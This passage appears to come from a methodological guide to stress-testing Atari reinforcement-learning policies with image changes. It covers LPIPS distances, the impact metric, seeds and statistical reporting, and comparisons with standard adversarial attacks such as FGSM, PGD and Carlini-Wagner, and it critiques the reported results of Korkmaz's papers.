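The next table gives Korkmaz's settings, with the average LPIPS distance in brackets. The conference paper lists the settings without explaining how Korkmaz chose them, and it gives no compression levels.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast (α, β) | 1.2, 40 (0.031) | 0.9, 20 (0.011) | 1.7, 40 (0.219) | 2.4, −275 (0.215) | 2.4, −260 (0.105) |
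| Median blur (window width) | 5 (0.167) | 3 (0.071) | 3 (0.035) | 5 (0.144) | 5 (0.201) |
| Rotation (degrees) | 1.4 (0.052) | 1.6 (0.028) | 3 (0.102) | 1.8 (0.042) | 5 (0.102) |
| Shift (pixels across, down) | 1, 1 (0.049) | 0, 1 (0.065) | 2, 1 (0.246) | 1, 2 (0.095) | 2, 2 (0.117) |
| Perspective (norm) | 1 (0.040) | 1 (0.012) | 3 (0.014) | 2 (0.042) | 3 (0.044) |
| Compression | (0.024) | (0.133) | (0.251) | (0.225) | (0.159) |

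The rotation distances for Pong and TimePilot, and their standard errors, match to four decimal places, although the games and angles differ. One game's values may have been copied by mistake.

Korkmaz does not state the pixel scale for brightness and contrast. Assuming 0 to 255, as the large offsets imply, and one round of clipping at the end, the settings have these effects:

| Game | Old values that turn black | Mid-grey (128) becomes | Old values that turn white |
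|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | none | 194 | 179 and above |
| JamesBond | none | 135 | none |
| Pong | none | 255 | 127 and above |
| Riverraid | 114 and below | 32 | 221 and above |
| TimePilot | 108 and below | 47 | 215 and above |

The JamesBond setting barely alters the picture. Black rises by 20 levels, white falls by about 5, and only greys within about one level of each other can merge. Korkmaz found that this small change removed 91 percent of the achievable score, which is strong evidence that the policy is fragile.

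The Riverraid setting is far harsher. Two objects with grey values of 40 and 100 would both turn black, and if they touched, no player could see the boundary between them. Evaluators need to check the frames before they count a low score at this setting against the policy.

The same setting produces different distances in different games. The Riverraid and TimePilot rules differ by only 15 grey levels, but the LPIPS distance is twice as large in Riverraid. The distance depends on the greys and shapes on the screen.

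In Pong, the LPIPS ranking is a poor guide to what a player can still see. The brightness change has a distance of 0.219 but keeps the ball 67 levels above the background, while the median blur has a distance of 0.035 and may erase the ball. A tester who accepted only changes below 0.1 would reject the brightness change and accept the blur.

### The dispute over "imperceptible" changes

Korkmaz calls the changes "visually imperceptible" and reports their LPIPS distances. Sun and colleagues reply that this is true only of small changes. They print examples of larger ones and say that people can easily detect the 3-degree rotation and the larger shift in Pong. Neither paper reports a test with human viewers.

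Experiments with photographs give a rough idea of what people notice. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) asked observers to pick the altered image from a pair. They picked correctly 75 percent of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty, when the rotation reached 3.6 ± 1.5 degrees. Four of Korkmaz's five angles are below 3.6 degrees, which seems to support the claim that the rotations are imperceptible.

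But a tilt is easier to see in Pong than in most photographs, because Pong's walls run level across the whole screen. After a 3-degree rotation, one end of each wall is about four pixels higher than the other, while the nearby frame edge is still level. If the program fills the empty corners with black, they also reveal the rotation. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues avoided black corners by extending the colour photographs with mirrored copies before rotating them.

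Shifts are easier to notice. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 people pairs of 256-by-256 photographs side by side and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "same" 80.7 percent of the time for a one-pixel shift, 56.0 percent for two pixels and 34.7 percent for three. One pixel in an 84-pixel frame equals about three in a 256-pixel photograph, so most people would probably notice even Korkmaz's smallest shifts in a direct comparison. Pong's two-pixel sideways shift equals about six, for which only 23.3 percent answered "same". However, these people knew that some pairs might differ, and a player has no unshifted frame to compare with.

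Sun and colleagues also object that LPIPS compares single frames, while a player sees a sequence, but their own results give this objection little support. They measured how much brightness would have to move, and how far, to turn one altered frame into the next. By this measure, a 1-degree rotation and a one-pixel shift were about as smooth over time as their attack. Two automatic detectors of unusual jumps also missed both changes. A fixed rotation tilts every frame equally, so it causes no jump after the first frame.

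Sun and colleagues are probably right that the changes are visible at the larger Pong settings. This weakens the claim that the changes are imperceptible, but it does not invalidate the test, which only needs the game to remain playable. A change has to be invisible only if someone wants to tamper with an agent unnoticed. A person would see at once that Pong's screen was tilted by 3 degrees but could still hit the ball.

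### Whether LPIPS suits game frames

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also estimated that people cannot tell two images apart when the LPIPS distance between them is below 0.017. Only three of the 30 distances in Korkmaz's table are that small: those for brightness and perspective changes in JamesBond, and for perspective changes in Pong. If this estimate is taken at face value, the other 27 changes would be visible.

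That threshold does not transfer well from one kind of image to another, though. On large photographs, a rotation of 0.15 degrees reached it, although people needed 3.6 degrees to notice. On small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, it took 3.7 degrees, close to the human result. None of the study's six measures, which include LPIPS and SSIM, matched human thresholds for every kind of change. An LPIPS distance, such as the 0.035 for a 1-degree rotation in Freeway, therefore does not prove whether people can see the change.

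Game frames differ from the images behind LPIPS more in content than in size. Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected judgements on 64 by 64 pixel patches of colour photographs with plenty of texture, while a Pong frame is mostly flat grey. The filters may respond weakly in flat areas, and scaling every list of responses to length 1 could then magnify trivial differences. The people who compared the patches also judged only how similar they looked, whereas a policy has to follow the ball and win the game.

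Small misalignments also make similarity metrics less reliable. Ghildyal and Liu checked which of two distorted images LPIPS rated closer to the original. Shifting both distorted images by one pixel reversed the ranking in 6.8 percent of cases at 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 2.8 percent at 256 by 256. SSIM's ranking reversed in 13.1 percent of cases at the smaller size. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) likewise found that small shifts reduced LPIPS's agreement with human judgements, though they reduced the agreement of older measures much more.

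LPIPS is still useful for comparing strengths of one change in one game, such as rotations of 1, 2 and 3 degrees in Pong. It is much less reliable for deciding whether a blur is milder than a rotation, or whether Pong frames have changed more than Riverraid frames. Anyone who reports it should name the network, the frame size, the pixel scale and how grey frames were converted to the network's three colour channels. Korkmaz explains the formula but does not name the network.

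### Checks on whether the game is still playable

The most direct check is to have a person play. The player should see the same small grey frames as the policy, enlarged to a comfortable size, and play several games with and without the change in random order. The games without the change must use the same resolution, because shrinking the screen may itself lower a person's score. If the two sets of scores are similar, the altered frames contain enough information to play well. A person can adapt to a tilted screen within a few minutes, so the tester should record early games separately from later ones.

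Counting the frames in which the ball stays visible, suggested earlier for median blur, also works for the other changes. The tester reads the ball's true position from the emulator's memory, calculates where the change should have moved it and measures its contrast with the background there. The tester might find, for example, that the ball differed from its surroundings by at least 20 grey levels in 98 percent of frames. For brightness and contrast, the tester should also check whether objects with different greys have become the same shade. This check takes little enough computation to run at every strength, but someone must decide in advance which objects matter.

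A tester can also train a new policy from scratch on the altered frames, with the same network and amount of training. If it reaches the usual score, the altered frames still contain the information needed to play well, and the original policy failed to use it. A lower score is inconclusive, because the change may have removed information or only slowed learning.

In a similar experiment, Sun and colleagues continued training DMBP's image generator on randomly rotated and shifted frames, then tested it at Korkmaz's Pong settings. The defended agent scored 20 out of a maximum of 21 with the 3-degree rotation, and 18.8 with the shift of two pixels across and one down. The visible changes left enough information for nearly perfect play, at least when the agent could also use its recent history.

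These checks can give conflicting results. A new policy trained on blurred Pong frames might still win even if the blur has erased the ball, perhaps by following the opponent's paddle. Even then, the original policy's failure on those frames is poor evidence that it is fragile.

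## Running the test and scoring it

Once a tester has picked a change and checked that the game is still playable, running the games is easy, but comparing the scores can mislead in several ways.

### The test loop

The tester first freezes the policy, so that its network weights stay the same throughout. The steps below follow the algorithm in Korkmaz's conference paper, with the clean games written out:

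1. Load the frozen policy. Fix the image change, its strength and the number of games.
2. Play the clean games. At each step, show the policy the ordinary frame s, take the action with the highest value and let the emulator advance. Record the final score.
3. Start the changed games from the same random seeds, the numbers that set the game's random events.
4. At each step, compute the changed frame s + ξ(s) and let the policy choose its action from that frame alone.
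5. Send the action to the emulator, which advances from the true state and returns its normal reward.
6. Add the reward to the score, and add the LPIPS distance between s and s + ξ(s) to a running total.
7. When the game ends, record the score and divide the total distance by the number of steps.

Korkmaz describes the algorithm's result as an average distance, but step 7 of the printed version leaves out the division. The average covers only the frames the policy reached, so two policies can produce different distances under the same change because they play differently. To compare the strength of changes, a tester can instead measure the distance on one saved set of frames.

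*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) suggests the shared seeds used in step 3. If the game is deterministic once the seed is fixed, a frozen agent repeats its behaviour exactly, so the clean run shows what would have happened without the change. Fujimoto and colleagues let the agent play normally for half of the episodes before introducing the change. The two groups should match until then, so an early difference means there is uncontrolled randomness, such as small variations in graphics-card calculations.

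Each game needs a different seed. A policy that always takes the top-valued action in a game with no randomness will play the same way every time. Testers usually avoid this by starting each game with a random number of idle steps, or by making the emulator repeat some actions at random.

### From scores to impact

Korkmaz measures the damage as the share of the achievable score that the change destroys:

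impact = (clean score − changed score) / (clean score − minimum score)

Pong scores run from −21 to 21. A policy that normally scores 21 and falls to 11 has lost 10 of 42 points, an impact of about 0.24. A fall to 0 gives 0.5, and a fall to −21 gives 1. If the score rises, the impact is negative.

The formula puts games with different scoring on one scale, but it becomes unstable when the clean score is close to the game's minimum. A Pong policy with a clean score of −18 is only 3 points above the minimum, so losing one point gives an impact of 0.33, and with a clean score of −21 the formula divides by zero.

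A low impact also doesn't mean that a policy plays well. Suppose one policy's score falls from 21 to 0 and another's falls from −11 to −15. Their impacts are 0.5 and 0.4, yet the first still plays far better. Readers need the clean and changed scores next to every impact.

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added increasingly strong noise to the frames shown to trained agents. Relative to their own clean scores, agents that learn a policy directly lost less than agents that learn action values, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the action-value agents had higher scores overall. They left three games out of the curves based on each algorithm's own score because at least one algorithm had done worse than random play without noise.

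### Choosing the minimum

A policy with no skill scores close to the minimum in Pong, but not in every game. Korkmaz's results for TimePilot, in which the player shoots down aircraft, imply a clean score of about 9,440 and a minimum of 0. Under the six named changes, the policy scored between 3,150 and 3,980, so the impacts are around 0.6, which looks like partial failure.

An agent that presses buttons at random scores about 3,570 points in TimePilot, according to the 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN. With that score as the minimum, the six impacts are between 0.93 and 1.07, so the changes removed all or nearly all of what the policy had learned. The random-play score depends on how games start and how long they may last, so a tester should measure it again in the setup used for the test.

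A policy can score below random play, for example by repeating one harmful action. The same *Nature* paper lists about 1,340 points for random play in Riverraid, and the policy scored less than that under five of Korkmaz's six changes. When random play is the minimum, impacts can therefore exceed 1, and capping them at 1 would hide results worse than random play.

Impacts are comparable across papers only if the papers also use the same minimum score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) uses the score an agent gets by choosing the worst possible action in every state. That minimum can vary with the policy, whereas the 2023 paper fixes one minimum per game.

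### Why one strength is not enough

A test at a single strength often gives every policy nearly the same result. When Korkmaz compared three training methods in BankHeist and Pong, 32 of the 36 impacts were 0.95 or higher. Scores this high show that all the policies fail, but not which one would have withstood a milder change.

A severity sweep runs the same change at many strengths, which have to include mild ones. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested Pong with four corruptions at five strengths each, and their trained agents failed on almost all 20 versions. Even their weakest noise, about 20 grey levels, was probably too strong to separate good policies from poor ones.

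The invented results below show how to read a sweep. Each number is the impact of a rotation on a Pong policy.

| Rotation | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5° | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1° | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 1.5° | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2° | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 3° | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 5° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A test at 1 degree would favour A, one at 3 degrees would favour B, and one at 5 degrees would show no difference. In the sweep, B starts losing points almost at once, and A only after 1.5 degrees. If the tester counts an impact of 0.1 as the start of the decline, the decline begins at 0.5 degrees for B and just after 1.5 degrees for A. The tester should choose this threshold before seeing the results.

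A steeper decline gives less warning. A's impact rises by 0.65 between 1.5 and 2 degrees, a loss of about 27 points, while B's rises by roughly 0.25 per degree until 3 degrees. A is the better choice if the tilt is certain to stay below 1.5 degrees, but B is safer if it might reach 2 or 3.

A sudden drop in score can also come from the frames. A median blur has no setting between a window of 1 pixel, which changes nothing, and a window of 3, which may erase the ball. The tester should look at the frames on both sides of any sudden drop before attributing the drop to the policy.

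The average score over a whole sweep still depends on the chosen strengths. For example, adding rotations of 7 and 10 degrees to the table would bring the averages for A and B closer together. For changes that can go either way, the sweep should cover both directions, such as clockwise and anticlockwise rotation, or contrast factors below and above 1.

Testing at a range of strengths also matters for policies trained to withstand a change of one strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained against adversarial perturbations of a constant size did well near that size but not against much smaller or larger ones. Testing such agents only at the training strength would make them look more robust than they are.

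### Controls

Each of these controls rules out a different explanation for a low score:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same code with the strength set to zero | A programming error lowered the score |
| Random noise of equal norm | Any pixel change of that size would do the same damage |
| An agent that acts at random | The remaining points reflect remaining skill |
| Several games per network | The policy had an unlucky game |
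| Several networks trained from different seeds | One network has an unusual weakness |

The tester builds the noise control by drawing a random value for every pixel, then scaling the whole pattern until its Euclidean length equals that of the tested change. Korkmaz did this in the 2022 paper for adversarial perturbations in six games. The noise had impacts of 0.03 to 0.08, so the size of the perturbations alone could not explain the much larger losses many of them caused.

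That result depended on choosing a size at which noise is almost harmless. Named changes often alter pixel values much more. Brightening every pixel by 20 levels has the same norm as noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels, which is about as strong as Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's weakest noise. If both the noise and the brightening destroy the score, the control provides little evidence about why the brightening does so.

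Blur that erases Pong's ball changes the frame by a norm of only about 200. Noise with the same norm amounts to 2.4 grey levels and would probably be harmless. The tester might then conclude that the policy is especially weak to blur, when the blur has simply removed the ball. The noise control therefore can't replace the check that the game is still playable.

The clean score may be too high if the tester picked the policy as the best of several. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) point out in *Let's Play Again* that the policy that scores best has usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose a policy that averages 15 in Pong scored 18 in the games used to select it. If the tester keeps 18 as the clean score, games with changed frames that average 15 give an impact of 0.08, even though the change had no effect. Playing new clean games after the selection removes this bias.

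### Ten games are not ten networks

Training starts from random weights and includes random exploration, so the same method produces a different network each time. Korkmaz reports averages and standard errors from "10 independent runs" but does not say whether a run is a new network or another game played by the same one. TimePilot awards points in hundreds, so the average of ten single games would be a multiple of ten, as every reported TimePilot average is. The 2022 paper reports averages over 10 episodes. The later results probably also come from ten games by one network for each training method.

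A standard error estimates how much an average would vary if the tester repeated the experiment. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent results. If all the games come from one network, the standard error covers only variation between that network's games. Let σ_b be the standard deviation between networks and σ_w the standard deviation between games of one network. With N networks playing K games each, the variance of the average is

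σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N × K).

More games shrink only the second term. Suppose changed Pong scores vary by 6 points between networks and by 3 between games:

| Design | Standard error calculated from games alone | True uncertainty about the training method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 network, 10 games | 0.95 | 6.1 |
| 1 network, 1,000 games | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| 10 networks, 1 game each | 2.1 | 2.1 |

After a thousand games, the tester knows almost exactly how one network behaves. That is enough if the question is about that network, for example because someone plans to use it. To claim that one training method produces more fragile policies than another, the tester needs several networks trained with each method.

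Networks trained with different seeds can perform very differently. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports two robot-arm policies trained on the same 100 demonstrations with different seeds. One succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while the other failed all ten and did so again in a repeat test. Repeating the test on only the second policy would have given consistent but misleading evidence about the training method.

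Averages can also hide how one network's scores vary. Clary and colleagues trained ten networks for each game and had each network play it 100 times. In Q\*bert, one algorithm's scores formed two separate clusters. Its average was 2,425 with a standard error of 54, but scores near 2,425 were among the rarest. A stress test can produce the same pattern if a change ruins some playthroughs and doesn't affect others, so the tester should plot the individual scores.

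Korkmaz's error figures need a further check. For compression in Pong, the score is −19.4 with a standard error of 0.428. Dividing that error by Pong's 42-point range gives a standard error of 0.010 for the impact, but the table lists it as 0.032, which is √10 times as large. The larger figure is probably the standard deviation over ten runs, although the paper labels it a standard error.

Several other Pong impacts are 1.0 with an error of zero because all ten games ended at −21. This doesn't mean the policy would always score −21, since a policy that avoids that score in a quarter of its games would still get it ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time.

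### How many networks, and how to report them

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". The number of networks needed depends on the size of the difference that the tester wants to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to further training of existing models with reinforcement learning, uses a calculation in which halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds. With the usual settings (a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), the standard formula is

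networks per training method ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation between networks / difference)².

If impacts vary between networks with a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.2 between methods takes 16 networks per method, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 63.

Few projects can train a policy with many seeds. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95 percent confidence interval averaged across tasks was about ±90 percent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five. A few runs can also agree by luck. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the next 17 results differed from the first three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that one DQN example needed about 20 runs for reliable intervals.

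Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, give the most widely used advice for working with 3 to 10 training runs. They score each run by its average over 100 games, then calculate a bootstrap confidence interval. For a stress test with ten networks, the tester draws ten at random with replacement, keeping each network's clean and changed scores together, and calculates the average impact. The tester repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the averages form the interval. Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals are too narrow with only three runs.

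To compare two training methods, the tester should calculate an interval for the difference between them, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. The tester should also correct for the number of comparisons, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends. Six changes, five games and three training methods give 90 impacts, and even if none of the changes had any effect, four or five of the intervals would exclude zero by chance.

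Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) uses it for Atari agents in normal and altered games. The interquartile mean measures typical performance well but can hide the failures that a stress test is meant to find. If eight of ten Pong networks score 21 after a change and the other two score −21, the interquartile mean is still 21, while the ordinary mean is 12.6. A tester who reports the interquartile mean should also report the worst result and the number of networks that collapsed.

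Some recent tests include several networks. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports robustness tests on all ten trained agents for each of four algorithms.

### Changed actions and unfinished tasks

The action-change rate is the share of steps on which the altered frame changes the policy's chosen action. To measure it, the tester runs the policy on both versions of each frame, sends only the choice from the altered frame to the game, and counts the steps where the two choices differ. In the 2022 paper, Korkmaz records both the action the agent would have taken and the one it took. These pairs show whether the errors are scattered across actions or concentrated on one. In CrazyClimber, 71 percent of the changes caused by one adversarial perturbation were to a single action, and the agent got stuck.

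Some changes of action don't affect the game. Atari games often have separate actions for moving left and for moving left while firing, and in RoadRunner both move the player directly left. Where firing has no effect, the tester can count such pairs as one action. Even then, the rate of changed actions cannot replace the score, as Sun and colleagues' Freeway results showed. A low rate with a high impact suggests that the policy fails at a few decisive moments, or that early errors lead it into positions from which it can't recover.

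The tester should also record whether the policy completes the task. A Pong policy whose score falls from 21 to 1 has an impact of 0.48 but may still win most of its games. In games that reward partial progress, an agent can keep a decent score without ever finishing. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) found that image filters cut the success rate in a platform game from 83 to 11 percent, while the distance travelled fell by only 12 percent. Completion can also mislead. A policy that only ran right and jumped succeeded in 59 percent of games, but its return was far worse than that of the trained agents.

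## Comparing the test with worst-case adversarial attacks

A stress test applies a chosen image change, such as a 3-degree rotation, while an adversarial attack searches the enormous number of possible changes for one that makes a particular policy fail. When Korkmaz compared the two approaches in five Atari games, the chosen changes usually did at least as much damage as the attack. However, the attack was not designed to lower the score as far as possible, which limits what the result proves.

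### How an attacker computes the change

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method, an existing attack on image classifiers, to policies that play Atari games. For a Q-network it has five steps:

1. Feed the frame s into the network and note the action a* with the highest value.
2. Turn the action values into probabilities: p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.
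3. Compute the loss J = −log p(a*), which rises as the probability of a* falls.
4. Compute the gradient of J, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the loss.
5. Move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: s + ε × sign(∇J).

The attacker uses the probabilities only to compute the gradient. The policy still takes the highest-valued action, but that choice changes in jumps as the frame changes, so the gradient of the choice is zero for almost every frame.

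An adversarial attack does much more harm than random noise because its effects on the action values add up instead of mostly cancelling. Suppose that changing any one of the 7,056 pixels from black to white would change the gap between the top two action values by 0.001. Moving every pixel by one grey level in the harmful direction then narrows the gap by 7,056 × 0.001/255, or about 0.028. If the directions are random, the typical change is only √7,056 = 84 times the effect of one pixel, or about 0.0003. When the best action leads by 0.02, the attack therefore changes the policy's choice, but the noise does not.

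The attack's formula depends on how the size of the change is measured. Under an l2 limit, the attacker adds the gradient itself, scaled to the allowed length. Under an l1 limit, which caps the sum of all pixel changes, the attacker concentrates the entire allowed change in the few most influential pixels. Huang and colleagues found that this produced a fake ball below the real one in one Pong frame, so even a worst-case pixel attack can alter what the frame depicts.

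They also found that even attacks with an l-infinity limit of 0.001, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, often cut the score by half or more. That limit is about a quarter of a grey level, so storing the frame in whole grey levels would round the change away. An attacker could use it only by altering the values just before they enter the network.

Projected gradient descent replaces the single step with several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use for a DQN, each of K steps is

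s(k+1) = s(k) + (ε/K) × sign(∇J at s(k)), starting from the original frame.

With a limit of 15 grey levels and ten steps, each step moves a pixel by 1.5 levels, so no pixel can end up more than 15 levels from its original value. Other versions take larger steps and clip any pixel that leaves the allowed range.

The Carlini and Wagner formulation fixes the outcome and minimises the size. The attacker looks for the altered frame ŝ that solves

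minimise ‖ŝ − s‖, subject to argmax Q(ŝ, a) ≠ argmax Q(s, a).

This is the smallest change that makes the network choose a different action. Because the condition is hard to handle directly, Korkmaz gives a version that minimises c × J(ŝ) + ‖ŝ − s‖². The term J falls as the network moves away from its original choice (the reverse of the loss above), and c sets the weight of J relative to the size of the change. An elastic-net version adds the sum of absolute pixel changes, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels.

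### What each method needs

| Method | What the attacker or tester computes | Network weights | Work per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | The most harmful direction at a fixed size | Needed | One gradient |
| Projected gradient descent | A series of steps within a fixed size | Needed | One gradient per step, often ten |
| Carlini and Wagner | The smallest change that alters the action | Needed | A separate optimisation |
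| Named change | Nothing about the policy | Not needed | One image operation |

In their usual form, the three attacks also require the attacker to read each frame, compute the change and pass on the altered frame before the policy acts. Korkmaz calls this a strong assumption about the adversary.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Sun and colleagues measured about 0.02 seconds per frame for projected gradient descent with ten steps, which adds 40 seconds to a game of 2,000 steps. They describe blur, brightness and compression changes as instantaneous. An attacker can also reduce the computation by altering only some frames. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) presents a way to choose them using the agent's estimate of how well it is doing.

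A change such as blur or added brightness still has to be applied to every frame, but choosing it requires no calculation from the frame or the network. Outside a game, a camera mounted at a slight angle would alter every frame without any software.

An attack can depend on a particular policy even if it doesn't use the policy's weights. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) considers an attacker who sees only a policy's inputs and outputs, and Peng, Sun and colleagues also develop attacks for cases where the network is hidden. If an attacker tries changes on a policy and keeps those that work, the result depends on that policy.

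### The five-game comparison

Korkmaz trained the standard policies with double DQN and prioritised replay. Double DQN is a variant of DQN that overestimates action values less, and prioritised replay repeats the most informative past experiences more often. The table gives the impact of each change, with the average score in brackets.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
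|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner attack | 0.982 (15) | 0.451 (285) | 0.995 (−20.8) | 0.928 (1,168) | 0.567 (4,090) |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 (17) | 0.913 (45) | 1.000 (−21) | 0.951 (744) | 0.663 (3,180) |
| Median blur | 0.979 (18) | 0.635 (190) | 1.000 (−21) | 0.946 (820) | 0.589 (3,880) |
| Rotation | 0.997 (2) | 0.635 (190) | 0.990 (−20.6) | 0.942 (873) | 0.581 (3,150) |
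| Shift | 0.985 (13) | 0.865 (70) | 1.000 (−21) | 0.935 (988) | 0.623 (3,560) |
| Compression | 0.980 (17) | 0.884 (60) | 0.962 (−19.4) | 0.803 (2,589) | 0.578 (3,980) |
| Perspective | 0.998 (1) | 0.865 (75) | 0.996 (−20.9) | 0.968 (486) | 0.624 (3,550) |

The named change has the higher impact in 24 of the 30 comparisons. Some of the impacts do not match the scores. In TimePilot, for example, the scores under rotation and brightness changes are almost the same, but the impacts are 0.581 and 0.663. The count is also 24 when the comparisons use scores instead of impacts.

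Many of the differences are small compared with the reported errors. The attack's range (impact plus or minus error) overlaps the named change's range in 22 of the 30 comparisons, including all of those in Pong and TimePilot. The named change has the larger impact in seven of the other eight: rotation and perspective in BankHeist, perspective in Riverraid, and everything except blur and rotation in JamesBond. The attack has the larger impact in the eighth, compression in Riverraid.

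The printed errors on the impacts are probably standard deviations, as the Pong figures suggested earlier, which would overstate the uncertainty of the averages. The scores have smaller errors that look like standard errors. Using these, 13 of the 30 differences are more than twice their combined standard error. Eleven of the 13 favour the named change, and the other two, both for compression, favour the attack.

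That is better evidence for Korkmaz's claim, but six of the eleven come from JamesBond and are all compared with the same attack score of 285. The figures also probably all come from one network per game, so they are weak evidence of how another double DQN would perform.

The attack removed 93 percent or more of the achievable score in three of the five games, BankHeist, Pong and Riverraid, which left hardly any room for another change to do more damage. In Pong, blurring the screen lowered the score by only a fifth of a point more than the attack did, because the policy lost every game by 21 points under blur and sometimes scored once under attack. TimePilot has a similar problem, since all its scores are close to those of random play. The comparison shows that ordinary changes can ruin these policies about as thoroughly as the attack did. To find out which does so more efficiently, a tester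 would have to compare them at strengths where the policy still wins some games.

### Why the attack was a weak opponent in JamesBond

JamesBond has by far the widest gap. The policy scored about 520 on clean frames, 285 under the attack and 45 under a faint change in brightness and contrast.

This is largely because the Carlini and Wagner formulation finds the smallest change to the frame that alters the current action, regardless of what happens next in the game. The new action may be nearly as good as the old one, or the agent may be able to correct the mistake in the next frame.

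In the 2022 paper, Korkmaz found a case of this in the same game. Elastic-net perturbations computed afresh for every frame had an impact of 0.098, while a single perturbation computed from one random frame and added unchanged to every frame of another playthrough had an impact of 0.612. The fresh perturbations pushed the agent towards different actions in different frames, but the repeated one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

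Results from a different training method support the same conclusion. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested policies trained with A2C, which learns action probabilities alongside an estimate of future reward. The table gives some of the average scores. All changes in a column have the same size limit.

| Change to the frames | Qbert | Pong | SpaceInvaders | BeamRider |
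|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,564 | 21 | 634 | 15,222 |
| Random noise | 14,394 | 21 | 459 | 14,939 |
| Critic attack, one step | 168 | −21 | 150 | 208 |
| Critic attack, ten steps | 437 | −21 | 148 | 248 |
| Two-stage attack | 47 | −21 | 80 | 455 |

In Qbert, ten steps of optimisation did less damage than one. More steps should bring the attacker closer to its goal for each frame, but that goal is only a stand-in for a low final score. The two-stage attack did the most damage in Qbert and SpaceInvaders but not in BeamRider, so no single attack in the table is the worst case in every game.

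An attacker who wants the lowest possible score has to plan ahead. Sun and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues that treats this planning as a reinforcement learning problem. The policy under attack stays fixed as part of the environment, and a second agent learns which image changes reduce the policy's reward the most over a whole game. Korkmaz did not include this kind of attack in the five-game comparison, so the result shows only that named changes can match one well-known attack, not the worst possible change.

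### The comparison of perceptual distance

Korkmaz also reports that frames with the named changes look closer to the originals than attacked frames do. The named changes have a lower LPIPS distance than the attack in 27 of 30 comparisons, with the exceptions being blur in BankHeist and TimePilot, and compression in TimePilot. The attack's average distances are 0.066 in BankHeist, 0.262 in JamesBond, 0.613 in Pong, 0.271 in Riverraid and 0.134 in TimePilot.

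The attack minimises pixel distance rather than LPIPS, and a change with a small pixel distance can have a large LPIPS distance on a game screen. LPIPS may magnify faint differences in flat areas, which could be why the attack's LPIPS distance is so high in Pong.

Other gradient attacks produce much lower distances. When Sun and colleagues ran projected gradient descent in Freeway with a limit of one grey level, the LPIPS distance was 0.0018, about a twentieth of the distance for a one-degree rotation. In Pong, the same attack at the same limit lowered the score of a standard policy trained with PPO, another common method, from 21 to −21. Those two measurements come from different games and policies, but they suggest that an attack can ruin a policy's performance while keeping the frame extremely close to the original by Korkmaz's own measure.

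The 27 comparisons therefore apply only to the attack images Korkmaz produced, and are poor evidence that named changes are generally less visible than adversarial ones. The conference paper does not give the attack's size limit or its other settings, so another tester cannot check whether a smaller perturbation would have done the same damage.

### The choice of strengths

Korkmaz set the strength of the changes separately for each game without explaining how, and the 2021 workshop paper describes the changes only as minimal. The aim might have been to keep the changes faint, to make the score collapse, or both.

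If the settings were chosen to produce a low score, the comparison is less even than it appears, because trying several settings and keeping the worst is a search, even without gradients. That search would still be tiny compared with the attacker's, since a rotation has one adjustable number and a brightness change has two, while the attacker can set 7,056 pixels separately in every frame. A policy is still fragile if a few tries at one number are enough to find a setting that ruins it.

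Sun and colleagues provide a partial check by applying the same one-degree rotation and one-pixel shift in two games. In Pong, their standard DQN scored −20 and −21, losing nearly every point. In Freeway, the impacts were only about 0.22 and 0.24, and blur, the most harmful of the four changes they tried there, reached 0.47. The Pong result therefore does not depend on Korkmaz's particular angle, but the same mild settings do far less damage in Freeway.

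A fairer comparison would choose the strengths of both the named changes and the attack on one set of networks, then measure the damage on new networks trained the same way. It would also cover whole severity sweeps, plot damage against pixel distance as well as LPIPS, and include an attack trained to lower the final score.

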